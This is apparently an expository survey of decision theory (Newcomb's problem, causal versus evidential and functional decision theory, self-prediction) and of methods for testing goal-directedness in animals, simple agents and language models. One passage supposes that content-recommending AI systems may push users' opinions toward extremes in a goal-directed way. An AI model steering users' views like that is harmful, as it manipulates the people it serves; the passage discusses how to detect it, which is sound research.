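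Chevarie-Cossette (2020), in *Sceptical Deliberations*, thinks that efficacy isn't enough, though his target is slightly different. Some determinists believe that people could often have done otherwise, in whatever sense matters. He is concerned with "leeway sceptics", who believe that nobody ever has more than one course of action available. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person can deliberate rationally between two acts only if she can rationally decide on one of them.
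2. She can't rationally decide on either if she believes that one of them is impossible for her and doesn't know which.
3. A leeway sceptic believes this whenever she deliberates between two acts.
4. So a leeway sceptic can't deliberate rationally.

He supports the second step by pointing out that it is odd to say "I shall swim this afternoon, though I cannot." Decisions help people to plan, and nobody can plan around a swim she thinks she can't take. If Beau knows that one of two films is no longer showing, but not which, he can't sensibly promise a friend that he'll see either one. Similarly, Skye, a leeway sceptic, can't decide to go for a run while she thinks either running or swimming is impossible for her.

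Skye can answer that once she decides to run, she expects to run, and so believes that she can. Chevarie-Cossette replies that for a moment, before she forms this belief, she has decided on something that, for all she knows, she can't do. The problem lasts longer if she decides to visit her mother in a fortnight but suspects that she won't. Other people can suspect that they won't go and still believe that they can, but Skye has to suspect that she can't.

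But Skye "can't" visit her mother in a different sense from the one in which Beau can't see a film that isn't showing. She thinks that she would go if she kept to her decision, so it makes sense for her to buy a ticket and ask her brother to remind her, whereas no reminder would help Beau. Chevarie-Cossette allows that his argument fails if "can" just means that she would do it if she decided to, but he says that leeway scepticism is false in that sense. Skye could accept this, deny that she has alternatives in some deeper sense that matters to moral responsibility, and still think that deliberation requires only the conditional sense.

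Chevarie-Cossette is more persuasive when he argues that Kapitan and Pereboom require people to believe too much in order to decide. James decides to walk to work along Oxford Street rather than Divinity Street. He has no belief about whether Oxford Street is open, but he has no reason to think it is blocked, so he assumes for practical purposes that it isn't. This assumption seems to be enough for him to decide, as it is for the man in Alonso's example who relies on Maria to dance with him. James needn't believe that his decision would work, as long as he doesn't believe that it would be ineffective.

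### One scale for wanting and choosing

Decision theorists try to state exactly which option a person should choose, given how likely she thinks various things are and how much she values them. Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) uses the same scale to measure wanting and choosing. Every proposition has a *desirability*, which is roughly how welcome it would be to learn that it is true. Both the proposition that it will be sunny on Saturday and the proposition that the woman will hold a picnic have a desirability.

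To find the desirability of a proposition A, she considers the different ways in which A might be true, and averages their desirabilities according to how likely each would be if she learned that A was true:

Des(A) = P(S₁ | A) × Des(A and S₁) + P(S₂ | A) × Des(A and S₂) + …

Here S₁, S₂ and so on are states of the world, exactly one of which holds, and P(S₁ | A) is the probability of S₁ given A.

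Suppose she thinks there is an even chance of sun. A picnic is worth 10 to her in the sun and −2 in the rain, while staying at home is worth 2 either way. If holding a picnic gives her no evidence about the weather, its desirability is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4, so she should prefer it to staying at home. She can calculate the desirability of sunshine the same way. If she thinks it 75 per cent likely that she will hold the picnic, whatever the weather, the desirability of sunshine is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8.

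Sunshine therefore scores higher than either thing she could do, but she can't choose it, because an option in Jeffrey's theory is a proposition that the person can make true if she wants to. Choosing is a special case of preferring, in which the person picks the most desirable of the propositions she can make true. On this theory, a decision differs from a desire in what it can be about, not in how the person values it. The efficacy requirement only limits which propositions count as options. What an option would merely indicate counts towards its score in the same way as what it would cause.

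### Valuing acts by their effects

One event can be evidence for another without causing it. If a coin with an unknown bias lands heads, that is some reason to think it will land heads next time, although the first toss doesn't influence the second. A person's own acts can also be evidence of this kind. The statistician R. A. Fisher speculated that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer. If that were the whole explanation of the link between them, taking up smoking would be evidence that a person had the gene, but giving it up to avoid cancer would be pointless.

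David Lewis admired Jeffrey's theory for its simplicity, but objected that in cases like these it commends an irrational policy of "managing the news". A person following this policy might do something because it would be a welcome sign about matters she can't control. Philosophers who share this objection defend *causal decision theory*, on which a person should value an act by what it would bring about. *Evidential decision theory* is the view that she should value it as news, using Jeffrey's formula.

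Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, propose that someone making an important decision should ask, for each act, what *would* happen if she performed it. They developed a suggestion that Robert Stalnaker had made in a letter to Lewis in 1972. The probability of S given A is replaced by the probability that S would hold if she did A, which we can write as P(A > S):

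U(A) = P(A > S₁) × u(A and S₁) + P(A > S₂) × u(A and S₂) + …

The small *u* stands for how good each outcome would be. Gibbard and Harper call the result of this formula the act's *utility* and the result of Jeffrey's formula the act's *value*. Utility and value are the same for the picnic, because holding it neither affects the weather nor indicates what the weather will be. They differ for the smoker with Fisher's gene, because her smoking changes the probability that she has the gene, even though she would have the same genes if she didn't smoke.

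The formula runs into trouble when there may be no fact about what would happen. If nobody tosses a certain coin, it may not be true that it would have landed heads, or that it would have landed tails. Lewis's version avoids this by starting from *dependency hypotheses*. Each of these describes fully how the things a person cares about do and don't depend on what she does now. She works out how good the act would be if each hypothesis were true, and averages the results by how likely she thinks each hypothesis is:

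U(A) = P(K₁) × u(A and K₁) + P(K₂) × u(A and K₂) + …

The probabilities here don't change with the act, because the hypotheses are about matters she can't influence. James Joyce, another causal theorist, later proved a general theorem from which either causal or evidential decision theory follows, depending on how one interprets the probability of a state given an act. The dispute is therefore about which probabilities to use, since both sides think that people should maximise an average of how good the outcomes are, weighted by probability.

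### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case in which the two theories conflict is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick published in 1969. A woman faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take only the opaque box, or both. Someone has already predicted what she will do, and he put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he predicted that she would take only that box, but left it empty if he predicted that she would take both. She knows all this. Suppose she also knows that, whichever choice she makes, there is a 99 per cent chance that he predicted it.

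| | Opaque box holds $1,000,000 | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| **She takes only the opaque box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **She takes both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose also that she cares only about money, and values each dollar equally. By Jeffrey's formula, the two choices are worth the following as news:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

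An evidential theorist will therefore normally tell her to take one box. But her choice can't affect a prediction that somebody has already made. Let *p* be the probability she gives to there being a million dollars in the box. On the causal theory, she should use the same *p* for both choices:

- One box: *p* × $1,000,000.
- Both boxes: *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 = *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

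Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever *p* is. A causal theorist can also argue for it without probabilities. Either the million is there or it isn't, and in both cases she gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

The woman reasons much like the student who argued for not studying. Both divide the possibilities in two and find the same choice better in each. Causal theorists say that such reasoning is sound only if the person's choice doesn't *influence* which possibility holds. The student's choice influences whether he passes, but the woman's doesn't influence what is in the box. Evidential theorists require instead that the choice not be *evidence* about which possibility holds, and by that standard her argument is as bad as his.

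The story is far-fetched, but Lewis pointed out that a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma has the same structure. Two people who can't communicate must each decide whether to cooperate. Each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. If they know they think alike, each can treat her cooperation as a sign, though not a cause, of the other's.

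Neither theory implies that the woman can decide that there be a million dollars in the box. Evidential theorists agree that her options are taking one box and taking both, but they let her choice depend on how good a sign each option would be about something she can only hope for. Causal theorists think that the reason she can't choose the contents of the box is also a reason to ignore what her choice indicates about them. J. Dmitri Gallow, himself a causal theorist, puts the objection more carefully in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*. He thinks that managing the news isn't wrong in itself, but that evidential theorists manage the wrong kind because they treat news about what nature has already provided like any other news.

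### The case for taking one box

If a thousand people take one box and a thousand take both, the one-boxers will average about $990,000 and the two-boxers about $11,000. A causal theorist can answer that the predictor rewards irrational people, much as the billionaire in the toxin puzzle pays for an intention that nobody has a good reason to form. Each person would get more by taking both boxes, whether or not the million is there. The two-boxers are poorer because most of them face an empty box, not because they choose badly given what the boxes contain.

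Some philosophers think this answer becomes absurd if the prediction is certain to be right, since the woman then seems to be choosing between a million dollars and a thousand. The causal theorist Howard Sobel held that certainty makes no difference. If she takes one box and finds a million dollars in it, she would still have had $1,000 more by taking both. Causal theorists can also agree that she should have become the kind of person who takes one box beforehand, because that would have influenced the prediction. On their view, it may be rational to acquire this disposition even though acting on it is irrational.

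Ellery Eells, who defended evidential decision theory, thought that it needn't lead to one-boxing. Suppose Fisher's gene makes people smoke by giving them a craving for tobacco. A woman who notices the craving already has evidence that she carries the gene, and smoking gives her no more. Likewise, if her beliefs and desires cause both her choice in Newcomb's problem and the prediction, and she knows what they are, her choice may give her no further evidence about what is in the box. Eells's argument works well for the craving but is less convincing for Newcomb's problem, because we can stipulate that the predictor is still 99 per cent reliable about people who know their own beliefs and desires.

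Arif Ahmed accepts that evidential theorists should take one box, and argues that the causal theory gives bad advice in other cases. One of them, from his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), concerns a woman who is sure that determinism is true. She has to take one of two bets on the proposition that the past was such as to determine that she takes Bet 2:

| | The past determined that she takes Bet 2 | It didn't |
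|---|---|---|
| **She takes Bet 1** | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| **She takes Bet 2** | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

She can't influence the past, and Bet 1 pays more whichever way the past was, so it seems a causal theorist must tell her to take Bet 1. But she knows before she chooses that she will lose a dollar if she takes Bet 1, because the past then can't have determined that she takes Bet 2. She also knows that she will win a dollar if she takes Bet 2, because the past then did determine it.

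This is a stronger objection than pointing out that one-boxers end up richer. A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem can hope that the predictor has made a mistake, but nobody could win the $10 that makes Bet 1 look attractive. A causal theorist might leave out impossible combinations of act and past, but then has to explain why a choice may bear on the distant past in this problem and not on the prediction in Newcomb's. In the abstract of an earlier paper (2013), available on PhilArchive, Ahmed claimed that causal decision theory can escape a related counterexample only in a way that entails incompatibilism, the view that nobody is free if determinism is true. A causal theorist who holds that view can say that the woman doesn't have two options, but then has to side with van Inwagen against Kapitan or explain how people can deliberate without supposing that they are free.

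Foreknowledge raises a different problem and brings back the Idle Argument. Suppose a crystal ball that is never wrong shows the sick woman in good health next month. If she is certain that she will recover, the probability of recovery given that she doesn't call a doctor is 1, so by Jeffrey's formula she should save the doctor's fee. On the causal theory, she may still have reason to call, because she may think that she will recover only because she is going to call, and that she *would* stay ill if she didn't. Paying for something one is already certain to get seems strange, but not calling looks like the mistake that Chrysippus identified. Lewis thought such cases "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems". Gallow argues in *Decision and foreknowledge* that they pose no new threat to a suitable version of causal decision theory, though many philosophers have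 seen them as a special threat to the theory.

### Deciding for every copy of one's reasoning

Other theorists recommend one-boxing because they think a decision affects more than the causal theory allows. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call their version *functional decision theory*. They start with how the predictor might be so reliable. Perhaps he has an accurate model of how the woman reasons, and runs it to predict her choice. The model and the woman then go through the same steps, like two calculators working out 7 × 8. Neither calculator influences the other, but they show the same number because they do the same calculation.

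*Newcomb's Problem*, an article on the Alignment Forum, calls theories of this kind logical decision theories. It gives their general rule, which is that a person should decide as though she were choosing the output of her own decision procedure. That output affects both the prediction and what she does. If the output is "take one box", the predictor has probably foreseen it and filled the box, so she should take one box.

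This theory differs from the evidential theory. Fisher's gene doesn't carry out the smoker's reasoning, so the output of her reasoning makes no difference to whether she has the gene, and she may smoke if she likes. The theories also differ if both boxes are transparent and the chooser can see the million dollars. Her choice then gives her no further news, so evidential and causal theorists will both tell her to take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares would have her leave the $1,000, because people whose reasoning leads them to leave it are the ones who find a million there. Gauthier recommended drinking the toxin for a similar reason, and Bratman's objection applies here too, since nothing she does after seeing the money can affect whether it is there.

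A defender can reply that this objection assumes a choice should be judged only by its later effects. But to compare her options under this theory, the woman has to ask what would be true if her reasoning had a different output. If mathematics determines that output, this is like asking what would be true if 7 × 8 were 57, and it is hard to say what else would then have to change. It is also unclear how closely a predictor's model must resemble her reasoning to count as the same calculation, since he might predict her choice nearly as well from her age and occupation.

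Even if the theory is right, it would be odd for her to say "I've decided that he put a million dollars in the box." Aristotle said that nobody chooses to have sacked Troy, and yesterday's prediction is as much in the past as the sack of Troy. Functional decision theorists can instead say that she decides to take one box, and that the prediction depends on her decision, though not causally.

### Predicting one's own choice

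Calculating the desirability of sunshine required a probability that the woman would hold her picnic. Some philosophers deny that she can have such a probability while she is still deciding whether to hold it. Isaac Levi held that "deliberation crowds out prediction". Wolfgang Spohn held that no adequate theory of decision should contain probabilities for the acts a person is choosing between.

Part of their argument is about betting. The price someone will pay for a bet usually reflects how likely she thinks she is to win it. But suppose the woman is undecided between the picnic and staying at home, and someone offers her a ticket that pays $10 if she holds the picnic. She might pay $6 for it, or $9, because she can buy the ticket and then hold the picnic. The price she will pay depends on how much she would gain, not on how likely she thought the picnic was. Spohn also argued that probabilities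 of her own choices would be useless to her, because she should choose by comparing the options, and how likely she is to pick an option doesn't make it better or worse.

In a further argument, Levi considers a woman who knows which of her options is best and is certain that she will choose rationally. She can infer that she won't choose any of the others. But Levi thinks that if she is certain she won't do something, it is no longer an option for her. Her only remaining option is the best one, so telling her to choose the best option gives her no guidance.

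*Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* likens Levi's conditions on deliberation to Kapitan's. But Kapitan's and Pereboom's conditions leave more room for prediction than Levi's do. On Pereboom's view, only certainty about what one will do would rule out deliberating about it. This seems closer to ordinary life. A man who has ordered the fish on nine of his last ten visits to a restaurant may expect to order it again and still consider the other dishes.

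Wlodek Rabinowicz and Joyce both replied to Levi and Spohn in 2002. They argued that the betting argument shows at most that bets fail to measure a person's confidence when they give her a reason to act. She may still have some degree of confidence, which someone else can estimate without a bet by asking her how likely she thinks the picnic is, or by watching how many plates she buys. Joyce added that a person who regards herself as free can revise her belief about what she will choose as she deliberates. This is close to Velleman's idea of epistemic freedom, but on Joyce's view the belief can come in degrees before she has made up her mind.

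A causal theorist sometimes needs these probabilities, so the claim that they are useless is also doubtful. In a story that Gibbard and Harper use, a man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo, and he knows that Death has almost certainly predicted where he will be. The more confident he becomes that he will go to Aleppo, the more likely he thinks Death is to be waiting there, and the better staying in Damascus looks. If he then becomes confident that he will stay, Aleppo looks better. To apply the causal formula, he needs a probability for where Death will be, and that depends on what he expects to do. The woman's probability *p* in Newcomb's problem also depends on what she expects to do, but the causal formula recommends the same choice whatever *p* is.

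These cases don't show that people always have exact probabilities for their own choices. The man in Damascus may find that his confidence never settles. But it would be odd if he could estimate everyone's movements except his own, especially when Death has predicted his.

### Whether options are acts or decisions

Jeffrey's theory doesn't specify what a person can "make true", and the answer raises the same question as the power and belief readings of the efficacy requirement. Brian Hedden argued in a 2012 paper that ordinary acts don't make good options, because people are often unsure whether they can perform them. In an example like one of his, a hiker, Jane, comes to a raging creek. She can ford it, but she doesn't know that and thinks she has only an even chance of getting across if she tries.

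Suppose getting across is worth 10 to her, turning back 4 and drowning −100. If fording the creek is one of her options because she can in fact do it, it seems to be the best one, since *given that she fords it* she gets across and doesn't drown. But she would be reckless to try. Hedden concludes that her options are the *decisions* she is able to make. The value of deciding to ford the creek is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45, so she should decide to turn back.

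Limiting Jane's options to acts she believes she can perform would rule out fording the creek, but it's hard to say how confident she must be. People are rarely completely sure that they can do something, so requiring certainty would rule out almost all ordinary acts. With a lower standard, a smaller version of Jane's problem remains, because the value of an act still leaves out the chance of failing to perform it. On Hedden's view, that failure is one of the possible outcomes of her decision.

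Chevarie-Cossette objects to a similar retreat that he finds in the Stoics, who said that walking really happens in the soul. He points out that people don't fully control their attempts either, since someone who has decided to try to run may fall asleep or forget. Hedden can answer that this person did decide and only failed to carry out the decision. But people can also fail to decide. In another of Chevarie-Cossette's examples, Sophie has to choose which of her children to save, and realises while deliberating that she will be unable to decide. If she believed at first that she could make either decision, she was as wrong about her options as Jane might be about the creek.

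Treating decisions as options also means counting whatever follows from *making* a decision, including rewards that don't depend on acting on it. The woman in the toxin puzzle would get a million dollars for deciding to drink, so on Hedden's view she should decide to drink if she can. He can say that this decision isn't one of her options, because she can't make it when she sees no reason to drink. But then what she can decide depends on what she thinks she has reason to do, as well as on what her decision would bring about.

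## How goal-directed behaviour is tested in animals and machines

We can ask a person what she is trying to do, but we can't ask a chick why it runs to a food cup. It may run because running will get it food, or it may simply be drawn to any food it sees, whether or not moving towards it gets it anything to eat. The running looks the same in both cases, but only a chick that runs because running will get it food is doing anything like what a person does when she carries out an intention.

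In an experiment Hershberger published in 1986, chicks had to walk away from a food cup to reach it. This separates two explanations that predict the same behaviour when the food stays still. If food merely draws a chick, the chick will keep running towards the cup, however often this fails. If the chick moves because of what its movements achieve, it can learn to turn round. A chick that keeps running at the cup might just be slow to learn, so its failure wouldn't be conclusive. But if a chick walked away from food exactly when that was the way to get it, we could hardly say that food merely drew it.

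### Changing the outcome and changing the effect

The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson argued that only strict laboratory conditions can show whether an animal acts intentionally, as Rajcic and Søgaard report in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025). Merely approaching food doesn't show it. Two tests can provide better evidence:

- *The devaluation test.* Does the animal's behaviour change when the outcome loses its value?
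- *The contingency test.* Does it change when the act no longer produces the outcome?

Adams and Dickinson used devaluation with rats in 1981. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. In a devaluation test, the experimenter takes the rat away from the lever, puts it off the pellets, and then lets it press again. Ideally the lever delivers nothing during the test. Otherwise the rat might press less only because each press now brings something it dislikes. If it presses less from the start, it seems to be combining two things it learned separately, namely that pressing brings pellets and that the pellets are no longer worth having.

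In a contingency test, the rat still likes the pellets, but the experimenter now delivers them equally often whether or not the rat presses the lever. A rat that presses in order to get pellets should press less once it notices this, because pressing no longer gets it extra pellets.

An animal may pass the devaluation test without passing the contingency test. A chick that is merely drawn to food may still lose interest in the cup once it has eaten enough. On the account of intention as a desire with a belief, the devaluation test tests for the desire, and the contingency test for the belief that the behaviour would help to satisfy it.

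Psychologists and neuroscientists have contrasted goal-directed behaviour with habit for more than fifty years, according to *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* (Shimi, Campolo and Collman, 2021). Habits are automatic and take little effort, but they are inflexible. Goal-directed behaviour takes more thought and adapts more easily. A man who has just moved house may drive to his old address after work, although he wants to go home and knows the route no longer leads there. He formed the habit because the route used to take him home, but the habit no longer depends on that result.

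An animal that passes both tests is at least aiming at the outcome. The tests don't show that it has an intention, since it could pass them without deciding in advance what to do or making other plans to fit that decision.

### Systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar idea to systems of any kind, including artificial ones. It defines an agent, roughly, as something that would change its policy (the rule connecting what it observes to what it does) if its actions had different effects. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers cared more about cost.

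The main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares, which can go left or right to look for cheese. The cheese has a 90 per cent chance of being on the right and a 10 per cent chance of being on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose 75 per cent of the time and slips the opposite way 25 per cent. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, its chance is 0.3.

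If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is probably on the left, a mouse that wants cheese should start choosing left. It should also start choosing left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips 75 per cent of the time, since choosing left will then usually take it right. Hershberger's chicks similarly had to head away from the food to reach it. The mouse can adapt only once it is aware of these changes, which it might learn about from repeated trials.

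So far, this shows only that the mouse's choices depend on both the cheese and the ice. To find out what it values for its own sake, Kenton and colleagues add two conditions:

1. The system's behaviour still responds to changes in the thing it values when that thing no longer affects anything else.
2. The system's behaviour stops responding to those changes when the behaviour itself no longer affects anything.

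If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse has no reason to adapt to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means. But it does adapt to where the cheese is, even if getting the cheese has no further effects. If the mouse's choices no longer affect where it ends up, it has no reason to adapt to the cheese's location either. This last case is like a contingency test in which the act loses all its effects.

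Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a procedure based on experiments correctly identifies which variables represent an agent's decisions and which represent what it values. One assumption is that agents always respond to changes in the best possible way. Animals don't always do this, so one that fails to adapt may still have a goal.

The procedure counts something as a decision only if it can affect what the agent values, which is a kind of efficacy requirement. Kenton and colleagues describe a case in which this requirement gives the wrong result. Suppose Ruth's choice affects only what Omar gets, while Omar's choice affects what Ruth gets. The procedure doesn't recognise Ruth's choice as a decision. But if Omar adapts to Ruth's *policy*, which policy she has may affect what she gets, even though her act alone would not.

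Thermostats are a borderline case. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the cooler on whenever the room got cold, making the room colder. By this definition, the thermostat alone isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement, which means rewarding them for good results. The training process would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy usually won't adapt. Similarly, the learning that produced a rat's habit was sensitive to what pressing achieved, even if the habit is not.

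Testing whether a system adapts can also help separate the effects it is trying to bring about from side effects. Kenton and colleagues discuss systems that recommend online content and may make their users' opinions more extreme. Such a system is influencing opinions in a goal-directed way if it would recommend different content when those opinions responded differently. If its recommendations would stay the same, the change in opinions is more like the wear on a marathon runner's shoes, which the runner foresees but doesn't run to produce.

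### Whether a goal predicts what a system does

Experiments of this kind are not always possible, and some researchers try to infer goals just from what a system does. Shimi and colleagues explain a problem with this approach that the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah had raised. Any behaviour maximises *some* utility function, which is a function that scores each outcome by how good it is. For example, the function could assign 1 to exactly what the system did and 0 to everything else. By this standard, a falling stone has the goal of falling exactly as it does.

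According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, we take the "intentional stance" when we explain something by its beliefs and desires. He thinks this is justified when it helps us predict what the thing will do. Supposing that a thrown stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a curve, so we predict its path better with physics. But supposing that a chess champion wants to win is an easier way to predict that she will beat a beginner than studying her brain.

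Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this into a calculation. They compare two kinds of model. A *device* model gives a rule for reacting to the surroundings, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn". An *agent* model gives a goal, and predicts that the system will usually take one of the best actions for reaching it, with some mistakes. Before seeing any behaviour, they treat the two kinds as equally likely. The probability that the system is an agent is then

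P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

Here A is how probable the agent models, taken together, made the observed behaviour, and D is how probable the device models made it.

The test used a triangle in a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device models reacted to the triangle's last move and to whatever was directly in front of it. Each agent model had the goal of reaching one of the balloons. For several paths, the table gives the negative logarithm of the probability assigned by the agent models (A) and by the device models (D), so a lower number means a better prediction.

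| Path | Device models | Agent models |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 |

When the triangle went straight to a balloon, its path was nearly a thousand times as probable under the agent models as under the device models. Even a very roundabout route was attributed to an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach. Random moves were rated 92 per cent likely to be a device's, although neither kind of model predicted them well.

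These results depend on which models Orseau and colleagues included. The path that changed direction counted as an agent's only because they allowed agents to switch goals. Without goal switching, the agent models scored 92.14, much worse than the device models. The path that followed the walls counted as a device's, but none of the agent models had the goal of staying near the walls, so the comparison did not fairly test that goal. Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability is subjective and depends on the observer's background knowledge.

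The experimenter could also steer the triangle along any path she chose, so the calculation shows that a goal fits the path well, not that the triangle itself has the goal. Kenton and colleagues similarly object that a method that considers only what a system does may count the rock in the pipe as an agent. They add that a single choice between two acts is already so simple to describe that a goal can't shorten the description. Changing the pipe would help show whether the rock is an agent, just as changing the lever's effect helps show whether a rat presses it out of habit or to get food.

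### A measure of goal-directedness

Kenton and colleagues' definition classifies a system as either an agent or not. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how goal-directed a system is towards a particular outcome. Like Orseau and colleagues' method, MEG is based on how well a goal predicts behaviour, but it compares the prediction with pure chance rather than with a set of devices.

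To use it, we need to know what behaviour a goal predicts. An agent might pursue its goal with any degree of competence, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success that is possible. For each level, they take the most random policy that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the agent beyond how well it does. For a single decision, the measure is

MEG(π) = max over π* of E[log π*(D | S) − log(1/n)]

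Here π is the system's actual policy, D is what it does, S is what it observes, and n is the number of acts available. The model policies π* are the most random ones just described, and E is the average over what the system actually does. The measure is therefore how much better the best of these models predicts the system's acts than a random guess does. If there are several decisions, we add up the differences.

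Suppose a mouse can see whether cheese is on its left or its right, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model also predicts that it will do so with probability 0.8. Using natural logarithms:

- Prediction from the goal: 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50.
- Random guess: log 0.5 = −0.69.
- MEG: −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two acts, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score as the first, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give it a negative score instead.

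They also prove that a system always scores zero for a goal it cannot influence. For example, we might test whether a mouse's movements are directed towards sunshine. Sunshine is equally likely whatever the mouse does, so every policy is equally successful, and the most random one gives each move equal probability. Assuming the goal therefore doesn't help us predict the mouse's movements better than a random guess, and the score is log 0.5 − log 0.5 = 0.

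The mouse's zero score for sunshine means there is no evidence that it pursues sunshine, which is similar to the claim that nobody can intend sunshine but not the same. MacDermott and colleagues say that a lack of evidence does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. A zero score certainly doesn't show that the mouse has no *desire* for sunshine. Strawson's Weather Watchers would score zero for everything, since they don't act.

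The result also fits the power reading of the efficacy requirement better than the belief reading, because it depends on what really influences what. A man who dances for rain would score zero for rain, even though he dances because he thinks it works. We could get a different result by modelling the world as he believes it to be, with his dancing as a cause of rain. The devaluation test already takes his beliefs into account. If he stopped dancing because he no longer wanted rain, that would be good evidence that he had been dancing to bring it.

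MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure of goal-directedness on simulated agents in a grid of forty squares with a cliff along one edge. When they rewarded the agent for reaching a single square, the best policy scored 37.8 for that goal. When they rewarded it for reaching any of four squares, the best policy scored 18.9. More policies succeed at an easier task, so success is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing it. But when they searched for the goal that best explained the behaviour, the scores were 34.3 for the first task and 35.4 for the second. In the easier task, the best policy headed for the nearest rewarded squares, so the narrower goal of reaching only those squares explained its behaviour better than the goal the researchers had set.

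Any system that always responds in the same way to the same situation can get the highest possible goal-directedness score for the "goal" of producing its own acts, so measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would not be very informative. The score is also based only on the situations a system actually meets, so it may change if the system spends its time in different surroundings. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that intervening, as Kenton and colleagues do, might help separate real goals from ones that merely happen to fit.

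### Whether goals are in the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On their view, a score measures only how well a formal model chosen by the researcher fits a system. They apply this criticism to MacDermott and colleagues' measure and to attempts to find goals by looking inside a system.

One of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples is a mouse in a grid with no cheese. All its strategies are equally good ways of getting cheese, so they claim that wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese, and that any agent counts as goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. This seems to conflict with the proof that such a mouse scores zero. They acknowledge the proof in a footnote, but reply that zero is also the highest score available here, so all behaviours are *equally* goal-directed. That is true, but it is a weak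 objection, because a score of zero doesn't show goal-directedness even when it is the maximum, just as full marks in an exam with no questions don't show knowledge.

Their more serious objection is about how finely to describe a goal. Suppose a mouse reliably goes to some cheese. It may want that piece or any piece, to eat now or to keep for later. It may just want to stop being hungry, or to find something yellow. These goals predict the same behaviour in a small grid, so the measure can't distinguish them unless the researcher includes variables that separate them. Kenton and colleagues accept that their own procedure has a similar problem. If a researcher leaves out the variable an agent really values, the procedure may identify one of that variable's causes as the goal.

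Goal-directed behaviour is even harder to test with two mice when each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. A researcher then has to model what each thinks about the other, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that models simple enough to calculate with often leave out what matters in real situations.

Looking inside a system may not avoid these problems, because two systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means, so there may be no one thing to look for. To support this argument, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks. They then trained another program to tell which task a network had learned from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The program did no better than chance. This is some evidence that goals are hard to read from weights. It is weaker evidence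 against examining a network's internal activity while it works, as the researchers they criticise had done.

Rajcic and Søgaard are open to the reply that measures of goal-directedness are useful even if they rest on simplifying assumptions, provided that researchers state those assumptions clearly and use the measures only where appropriate. Dennett's view also suggests this reply. An observer chooses which models to compare, but which one predicts the mouse better doesn't depend on her choice.

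Experiments allow a stronger reply, because what the mouse does when we change the situation doesn't depend on how we describe its goal. To find out whether the mouse is after cheese or just something yellow, we can put a yellow block in the grid. To find out whether it is hungry, we can feed it first and see whether it still goes for the cheese. We have to think of these possibilities before we can test them, and some will always remain untested. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves propose simulating many interacting agents and watching how goal-directed behaviour develops under different constraints. Changing the constraints to see what happens is similar to the devaluation and contingency tests.

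The objection does show that we shouldn't expect a single number for how goal-directed a system is. We should ask how goal-directed it is towards a particular outcome, described in a particular way, when particular conditions change. The rat's behaviour may be sensitive to whether the lever works regardless of what we think, but we can say so only because we asked about the lever.

### Language models

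A system may fail to reach a goal because it isn't trying or because it isn't able to. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these. They define a model's goal-directedness as its tendency to use the resources and abilities it has to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

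A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it did no better than chance. In one task, a model has to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. Suppose two blocks chosen at random would make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and a model that made full use of its measuring skill would average 17. If it actually averages 16, its score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. A model with poorer measuring skill could score 1 with a lower tower.

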